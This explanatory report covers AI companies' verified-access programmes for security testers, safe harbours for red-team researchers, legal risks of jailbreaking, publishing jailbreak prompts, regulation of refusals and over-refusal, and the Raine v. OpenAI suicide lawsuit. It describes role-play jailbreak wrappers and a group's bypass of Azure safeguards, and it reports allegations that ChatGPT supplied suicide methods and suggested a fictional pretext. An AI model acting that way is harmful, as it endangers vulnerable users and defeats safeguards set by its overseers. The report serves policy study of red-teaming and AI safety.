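An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe the security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An organisation must provide much more evidence to get Red Team Access. An in-house team must show that its employer has a real security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs either certified testers, public evidence of its work, or a redacted test report. Anthropic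 reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Anthropic has to be able to check the evidence independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, describes a researcher whom the safeguards blocked one morning. Anthropic approved the researcher about three hours later, under an earlier version of the programme, once it knew more about them. The newsletter guesses that public work connected to a named organisation, such as published write-ups or conference talks, made the difference.

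Biologists have separate programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, and their test results differ because Fable has extra safeguards. OpenAI limits its biology programme to "select institutions that have service agreements", according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The company also concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

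### What approval changes

How much approval matters depends on the tier of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a log-in system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

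Blue made so little difference because it removed only the filters around the model, and the model still refused. OpenAI chose high-risk security requests, so the test doesn't show how much Blue helps someone studying malware or investigating a break-in. But it does show that a company can't always honour a permission by switching off a filter and sometimes has to train a different model.

Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards for approved users. The usage policy "still applies in full", including the ban on jailbreaking. Every tier also excludes extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. A verified tester who writes that the target is an ex-partner's phone should get a refusal, because the prompt contradicts the tester's permission.

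Anthropic warns that even approved members may still be blocked from work that their tier allows. With Daybreak, OpenAI may still stop a request that its systems classify as offensive or "too ambiguous to safely complete". Reduced refusals are also off by default, so a member who doesn't turn them on gets the same answers as everyone else.

In exchange, members give up some privacy. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can watch for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. OpenAI makes individual members sign in with a physical security key, which is a sensible precaution because a thief who stole a verified account would also get its permissions.

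OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that identity checks and job details are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A real penetration tester can still attack a system nobody asked them to test. Verification lowers the risk of misuse and identifies the user, but the company still has to trust that person about each prompt.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can join only the lowest tier at either company. OpenAI's lowest tier, Blue, doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest flagship, so independent researchers have to use an older model or accept the same refusals as the public.

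Anthropic's programme isn't open to people on its free plan. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can't get Red Team Access unless, among other things, it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gives further reasons for turning organisations away, which an honest applicant can do little about. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on. It also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access.

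Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI tells applicants who fail verification that its support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher at a large company describes seeking access for personal research. Anthropic had approved the researcher at once. The researcher passed OpenAI's identity check, but the application still failed, and support said it couldn't be escalated. This is one person's account, and the researcher suspected a bug. Even so, if two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same person, a refusal isn't good evidence that the person is dangerous.

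The largest group left out is people who want to test the model itself, because both programmes are for using a model to test other systems, such as a bank's server. There is no tier for a journalist checking whether a prompt about a sea cook makes a chatbot drop its rules, or for a researcher studying whether a chatbot treats ethnic groups differently when it plays a character.

Some of these people can test a system through a bug bounty. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced one for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on many questions, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Researchers from an earlier round took part, and others with experience could apply for an invitation. A bounty gives testers clear permission, but the company chooses who takes part and what they test, and the journalist's question about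 the sea cook would be outside the scope of this one.

### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who meet certain conditions. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed two for AI research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and more than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it would promise not to close their accounts for this testing.

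The technical promise probably matters more day to day. A company can suspend an account in seconds without going to court, and a researcher who loses access halfway through a study may have to abandon it. Longpre and colleagues found that fear of suspension or a lawsuit discouraged some researchers from testing models or publishing what they found. They also thought companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute, because a company that chooses the researchers can favour friendly ones. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, and that companies should give people a fair way to appeal.

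Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which borrows from how software companies handle security flaws. Researchers would follow agreed rules when looking for flaws and report them on a standard form. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour to the people who send them. A shared body would pass each report to everyone it affected. Sharing reports this way suits jailbreaks well, because a wrapper that works on one company's model often works on another's, and a tester who tells only the first company leaves the others exposed.

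In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other businesses, published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would otherwise forbid it. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it protects only people who test the systems of companies that sign up. OpenAI's published ban on unsolicited safety testing makes no exception for good-faith testing.

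### Why companies want control

The companies' best argument is that a promise to protect researchers would attract people who only pretend to be researchers. Someone who wanted a weapon recipe could send a hundred disguised prompts and, if caught, claim it was a study. OpenAI similarly notes of its security programme that malicious actors may try to use the same tools as defenders.

Supporters of a safe harbour can answer that its protection depends on what people do, not on whether they call themselves researchers. A tester who stops once the flaw is clear, keeps the output private and reports the flaw promptly has behaved differently from someone who collects harmful instructions and tells nobody. The company can check most of this afterwards, but not while the prompts are arriving. An automated system may therefore still suspend an honest tester, who would then need a successful appeal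 to get the promised protection.

Companies can also object that some tests are dangerous even when the tester is honest. If a researcher proves that a wrapper defeats the safeguards on biological weapons, the researcher's laptop may now hold usable instructions for making one. That is a good reason to limit such tests to invited researchers and to agree on what they may produce and store. The same danger doesn't justify these controls for tests whose worst result is a rude joke or a harmless fact such as a boiling time.

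Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs some power of this kind because it may have to act quickly against a stolen account. But a researcher whose next paper depends on that access has a reason to avoid annoying the company, and readers can't tell which findings went unpublished as a result. Letting a university or standards body approve testers would reduce that pressure, but the company would lose some control over who probes its models.

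### Legal risks for testers in the United States

Breaking a company's terms isn't in itself a crime, but two US laws could make some kinds of testing unlawful. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Congress wrote it to address break-ins, and it is much less clear whether it covers someone who logs in to their own account and types a misleading story.

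The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a database he was entitled to use, but he did it for money rather than police work. The Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad reason. By that reasoning, a subscriber who sends the ship's cook prompt does not exceed their access, because they are allowed to use the chatbot and to get its answer about the egg. A jailbreak that extracts another customer's data looks much more like entering a forbidden area. Jailbreaks that produce only forbidden text fall somewhere between, and the Court expressly left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

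Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under this law for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. Making a model reveal private data fits this definition fairly well, but showing that it writes insulting poems about one religion and not another may not, because that is a fairness flaw rather than a security flaw. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue if it has suffered a qualifying loss, usually at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a suspected attack can count towards that sum.

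Copyright law is the other source of risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, but in October 2024 refused one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI.

The refusal was less hostile to testers than it sounds, because the Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over accounts and platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account. This supports the argument for a safe harbour, since copyright law can't fix what researchers fear most. The refusal also leaves researchers without explicit protection if a company brings a section 1201 claim anyway.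 The next three-year round is due to end in 2027.

Breach of contract is the more common risk. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users agree to cover the company's losses from a breach, so a tester without permission could in principle have to pay those losses as well as being suspended. The best protection against all of these claims is a signed authorisation that names the systems, the dates and the kinds of test. It has to come from someone with the power to give it, so the bank's consent doesn't settle a dispute with Anthropic.

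### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

By contrast, Microsoft sued a group over misuse of its Azure OpenAI service in a case that became public in January 2025. According to the complaint, the group had collected stolen customer credentials, built software to get past the service's safeguards, and sold access along with instructions. The group's customers used the service to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft brought claims under computer-fraud and copyright laws, among others, and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used.

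The group Microsoft sued had almost none of the excuses a tester might have. It used other people's accounts, sold what it had found instead of reporting it, and harmed people outside the service. The stolen credentials alone make a strong case for unauthorised access, so Microsoft didn't need to persuade a court that a cleverly worded prompt is a form of hacking. The suit therefore offers little guidance on a researcher who uses a personal account and reports the result.

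Microsoft's lawsuit may still make testers nervous because it includes a section 1201 claim. The Register of Copyrights had just concluded that section 1201 wasn't the main obstacle for AI researchers, but Microsoft then used it over bypassed AI safeguards. Bringing a claim doesn't prove that the law supports it, and a court might treat a researcher differently. But a graduate student who receives a letter from a company's lawyers probably can't afford to test that in court.

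### Publishing the prompts

A tester who finds a working prompt has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets other researchers repeat the test and other companies repair their models, but it also lets people copy the prompt. Chao, Debenedetti, Robey and colleagues argued for openness in *JailbreakBench* (2024) because earlier studies had often withheld their prompts, so nobody could check the results. *JailbreakBench* provides a public collection of jailbreak prompts.

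Gated release is a compromise. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, a dataset's owner can require people to give their contact details and accept conditions before downloading it. The Allen Institute for AI does this with WildJailbreak and with WildGuard's training data. The owner can also approve each request by hand, but this has the same weakness as a verification programme, because an unaffiliated researcher may look less trustworthy than a careless one at a famous university. The owner also can't stop people from passing the file on once they have downloaded it.

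The ship's cook prompt needs no gate, but a reusable template deserves more care while it still works, which Inie and colleagues found may not be long. The model's answers are often the most dangerous part of a dataset, since a drug recipe remains usable after the company has repaired the model that wrote it. Researchers can often publish the prompts and withhold the answers without making the work much harder to check.

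GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has rules designed for conventional hacking. In 2021 it removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's email software, which drew complaints partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. It then revised its policy to allow security research that could be used for good or ill, but to ban using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. The policy clearly allows a collection of role-play templates for testing. The ban is harder to apply to a template that produces a drug recipe, because the harm isn't technical, and GitHub would have to rely on its other rules against unlawful content.

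On discussion sites, the rules depend largely on who runs the forum. Reddit bans illegal content and posts that help people make illegal transactions, but leaves most other decisions to each community's volunteer moderators, so one community may allow a jailbreak template that another removes.

AI companies have less control over what people post outside their products. Anthropic's usage policy applies to people who submit inputs to its products, so someone who writes a template and tries it on Claude may well have broken the policy, while someone who only reposts the template hasn't clearly done so. The rules therefore most restrict the people who test a prompt before sharing it, who are also the ones able to tell Anthropic whether it works.

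## What do laws and official standards require of providers?

People who write adversarial prompts are bound mainly by contract, but the companies that receive the prompts are also regulated. The main laws and standards in the European Union, China and the United States require companies to build safeguards, test them, report serious harm and, in some cases, explain their decisions to users. None of them makes a prompt harmful merely because of its wording. China's standard sets numerical limits on both how many harmful questions a model may answer and how many harmless ones it may refuse.

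### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act regulates companies that supply AI and organisations that use it in their work. Someone chatting with a model at home is neither, so the Act does not prohibit them from sending the ship's cook prompt.

The EU AI Act comes closest to defining a bad input in Article 15, which covers high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applicants. Providers must protect these systems, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. This describes a doctored image better than a role-play prompt. Even if a court applied the article to jailbreaks, it would require the provider to make its system resist them, and a user would not break the Act by sending one.

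Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Under Article 55, their developers must carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet these duties, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under these rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

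Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. The Code sets no threshold for sufficient robustness. Signatories also test their models before release, using methods such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail.

Signatories must keep monitoring the model after release. The Code suggests offering bug bounties, watching public forums for patterns of use, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. A jailbreak breaches these restrictions if the company's terms ban it, so the usage policy partly determines what the company looks for. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions.

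Under the Code, each signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on its model, listing the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. The Code does not require signatories to list styles of prompt, so it fits the request rule better than the evasion rule.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists the outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that causes none of these outcomes does not qualify, so the Fable 5 bypass presumably would not have counted, since Anthropic's account mentions no victim. Article 73 sets a reporting duty for high-risk systems, as the European Commission (2025)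 explains in draft guidance, and Article 55 sets another for the most advanced general-purpose models.

Under the Code, a company that learns its model was involved in an incident has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model's role. The company can describe the prompt later, in a root cause analysis that must include "the inputs used and any failures or circumventions" of safeguards.

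The Code has much less on over-refusal. In a recital, signatories recognise the value of reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which is what Anthropic tried to do in its August update to Fable 5. But recitals only guide interpretation, and the Code sets no numerical limit on wrong refusals.

### Which AI services the Digital Services Act reaches

The Digital Services Act (DSA) offers more to a user whose harmless prompt is blocked, but the user's rights depend on the kind of service the company runs. Article 14 requires all intermediary services, including search engines, to explain their restrictions and moderation tools in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous" language, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A regulator could reasonably ask whether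 OpenAI's ban on circumvention, which doesn't define "safeguards", is unambiguous.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions that their material was illegal or broke the provider's terms. The contents list published by the media law institute EMR (2022) shows that this article is in the part of the Act that covers only online platforms. A platform stores what users post and makes it available to the public, which a chatbot doesn't do with a private conversation.

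On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls this a first for an AI chatbot. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

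It isn't clear whether these duties under the DSA apply when ChatGPT answers the ship's cook from what it learned in training, without a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT doesn't always search the web before answering, and that the Commission apparently did not separate ChatGPT's functions. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

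Being a search engine doesn't bring ChatGPT under Article 20. Reddit, which the Commission designated on the same day, is a platform, so if it removes a post containing a jailbreak template, the person who posted it has a legal right to complain. If OpenAI suspends the same person for typing that template into ChatGPT, they have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own appeal process.

A chatbot inside a social network might be treated differently. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission thinks the DSA could cover large AI models if they are built into a service that is already designated.

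### China's limits on both kinds of mistake

In China, companies must file a public AI service with the authorities if it could shape opinion or mobilise people, and official standards describe how to assess the service before filing. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first detailed version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

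Both documents require a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce it to generate "illegal and unhealthy information", and to answer all others. To check this, the company builds one bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer.

| | 2024 document | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank of questions to refuse** | At least 500, covering 17 risks | At least 500, covering 17 risks |
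| **Bank of questions to answer** | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| **Random sample** | At least 300 from each bank | At least 300 from each bank |
| **Refusals in the first sample** | At least 95% | At least 95% |
| **Refusals in the second sample** | At most 5% | At most 5% |
| **Where the limits appear** | Main text | Appendix "for reference" |

With samples of 300, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second. A model that refuses everything or answers everything fails.

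With samples of this size, chance can affect whether a model passes. A model whose true rate of wrong refusals is exactly 5% has a slightly better than even chance of passing the second test, while a model with a true rate of 8% has about a 3% chance. The test should catch a model that is far too cautious, but it can't reliably distinguish a model with a 4% rate from one with a 6% rate.

The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The 5% limit stops a cautious company from having its model refuse all political questions. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must also be free of 31 listed risks, the first of which is inciting people to subvert state power, so a model can pass by giving officially acceptable answers.

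The 95% and 5% limits look less strict in law than in the table. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the 2025 version keeps the 90% requirement in its main text but moves these two limits to an appendix of reference methods. An assessor who follows the appendix must still find a model non-compliant if it misses either limit. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

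### Wrapped prompts in the Chinese tests

Neither Chinese document specifies how to classify a request inside a role-play or story. Under the basic rule, a model should answer the ship's cook, because giving a boiling time is not one of the listed risks.

The request for help with secretly tracking someone is harder to classify because the rule uses the word "obviously", and a user disguises a request so that the harm won't be obvious. Taken literally, the rule would require a model to answer a harmful request if it was disguised well enough. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and the separate limit on unsafe answers partly corrects it, since a tracking guide counts against the model however the prompt is worded.

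The standard also doesn't require the refusal test to include the tracking request. The first bank only has to cover the 17 risks in the standard's first two categories, which are content that violates "socialist core values" and discriminatory content. Invasion of privacy is in a later category, so questions about it are optional.

Companies build the banks themselves, so they decide whether to include wrappers. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions in the second bank are harmless requests inside role-plays. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that refused only those 12 would have a refusal rate of 4% and pass. Similarly, a model could answer every disguised request sampled from the first bank and still pass if those requests made up less than 5% of the sample.

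A test with only wrapped prompts would be much harder to pass. On the wrapped prompts in BELLS-O, neither Lakera Guard nor GPT-5.4 would have met both limits. These results suggest that passing on ordinary questions is weak evidence of passing on wrapped ones. They don't predict how a Chinese service would do, because the tests measured flags instead of refusals and used mostly English prompts.

A separate clause of GB/T 45654-2025 requires companies to continuously monitor what users type in order to prevent "malicious input attacks", including injection and adversarial attacks. The clause doesn't require the model to refuse every such input, so a company could log the ship's cook prompt as suspicious and still answer it, which is close to the two-label rule.

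The 2024 document was harsher on users than the 2025 standard. It told companies to take measures such as suspending service after three consecutive illegal or unhealthy inputs, after five in a day, or if a user was "obviously inducing" the model to produce such content. The 2025 standard lets each company set and announce its own number of repeated inputs, and it drops inducement as a separate ground. It therefore no longer calls for suspension after a single attempt at inducement, though a company's contract may still allow it.

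### NIST's taxonomy and US state laws

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI gives companies and researchers a common vocabulary but imposes no duties. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and by when in the system's life the attack happens. With generative models, an attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or enable misuse. Jailbreaking belongs mainly under misuse, so the ship's cook prompt is not an attack if there is no restriction to get around.

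California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Under the law as enacted, these incidents include a death after someone steals a model's weights and harm from a catastrophic risk. One kind of incident involves a model deceiving its developer, but a user's successful jailbreak of a model is not an incident in itself.

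New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers large developers and severe harms, and requires those developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Neither law limits how often a model may refuse a harmless request.

Both states have a separate law on companion chatbots, meaning systems that can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. These laws are more relevant to the person in distress who says a question about suicide is for a story. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. New York's law requires reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

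California's rule therefore focuses on the answer, while New York's focuses on the prompt, which it treats as a sign that the user may need help rather than as an offence. An operator that checks only for direct statements may miss a user who conceals that need in a story, and a court might have to decide whether such checks were a reasonable effort.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out their allegations, which they still have to prove.

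The family says OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's safeguards before Adam tried to get past them. Under its early rules, ChatGPT had to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI instead told it to give users a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". The family's lawyer told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

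A model can have good reason to continue such a conversation. The family's stronger allegation is about what ChatGPT said in it. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, going from a few dozen messages a day in January to more than 300 by April. According to the complaint, it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note.

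The family also alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested a fictional pretext, by offering to help if Adam was asking as a writer. But the last exchange, as the complaint quotes it, contained no such pretext. Adam told ChatGPT what he was preparing, and it replied, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." If the quotation is accurate, a fictional pretext doesn't explain ChatGPT's failure in that exchange.

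The family also says OpenAI had warnings. Its monitoring system flagged Adam mentioning suicide more than 200 times, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

OpenAI denies liability. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it argues that if anything caused the harm, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* lists the terms the company relies on, which bar teenagers from using the service without a parent's consent and bar everyone from bypassing protective measures or using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also invokes Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

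According to Storyboard18, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also says that the family quoted his chats selectively, and it has given the court full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" in a statement quoted by PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. He objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

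The family has asked for a jury trial, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet on the circumvention argument. Other cases have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026, along with five private complaints. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in San Francisco that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

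### Liability after a bypass

A user's breach of contract doesn't automatically release the company from responsibility for a defective or carelessly designed product. In California, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from misuse it could reasonably have foreseen, although a court may reduce the damages if the injured person was partly at fault.

"Unforeseeable" is therefore the most important word in OpenAI's list, and probably the hardest to defend. A company that bans circumvention in its terms evidently expects some users to try it. Developers test their models for jailbreaks, and the EU's Code explicitly calls for safeguards that withstand them. If ChatGPT did suggest the writer's framing, Adam's use of it is even harder to call unforeseeable.

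OpenAI has stronger arguments than its terms of use. No safeguard stops everyone, and negligence law requires only reasonable care. If the transcripts show that ChatGPT repeatedly and clearly urged Adam to get help, and that he worked hard to get past this, a jury might put less of the responsibility on the company. The referrals will count for less if the transcripts show that ChatGPT gave in easily, or continued after he had dropped the story.

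The contract matters less when the victim is someone other than the user. Suppose a stalker disguises a request for help tracking an ex-partner, and the model helps. The stalker is the main wrongdoer, but the ex-partner never agreed to the company's terms and didn't break them. If the ex-partner sues the company, a court would have to consider whether the company took reasonable care against a disguise it could have expected, and whether the model's answer contributed to the harm.

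A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so the law wouldn't prevent a defence like OpenAI's.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective, and they can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. European courts are likely to face the same dispute over bypassed safeguards.

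### Calling a vulnerable user "adversarial"

"Adversarial" is a useful word for security engineers, who have to plan for people trying to defeat a system. In a case like Adam's, it describes a teenager in danger as the system's opponent. The label may be accurate for some of his prompts, if he did use a false story to get past a safeguard, but it is a poor guide to what the company should have done next.

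A user who tries ten stories to get a drug recipe probably wants the recipe. When the subject is suicide, the same persistence is evidence that the person is at greater risk, which gives the company more reason to respond with help. A system that suspends accounts after enough evasion flags would cut the user off at the worst time, and might end the only conversation in which the person had mentioned the danger.

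A suicidal user who invents a story to get around safeguards breaks OpenAI's terms, but is also someone New York's companion law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect. A company can comply with both if it uses the evasion label only to repair its safeguards and sends anything that suggests self-harm to a separate process that first checks whether the user is safe.
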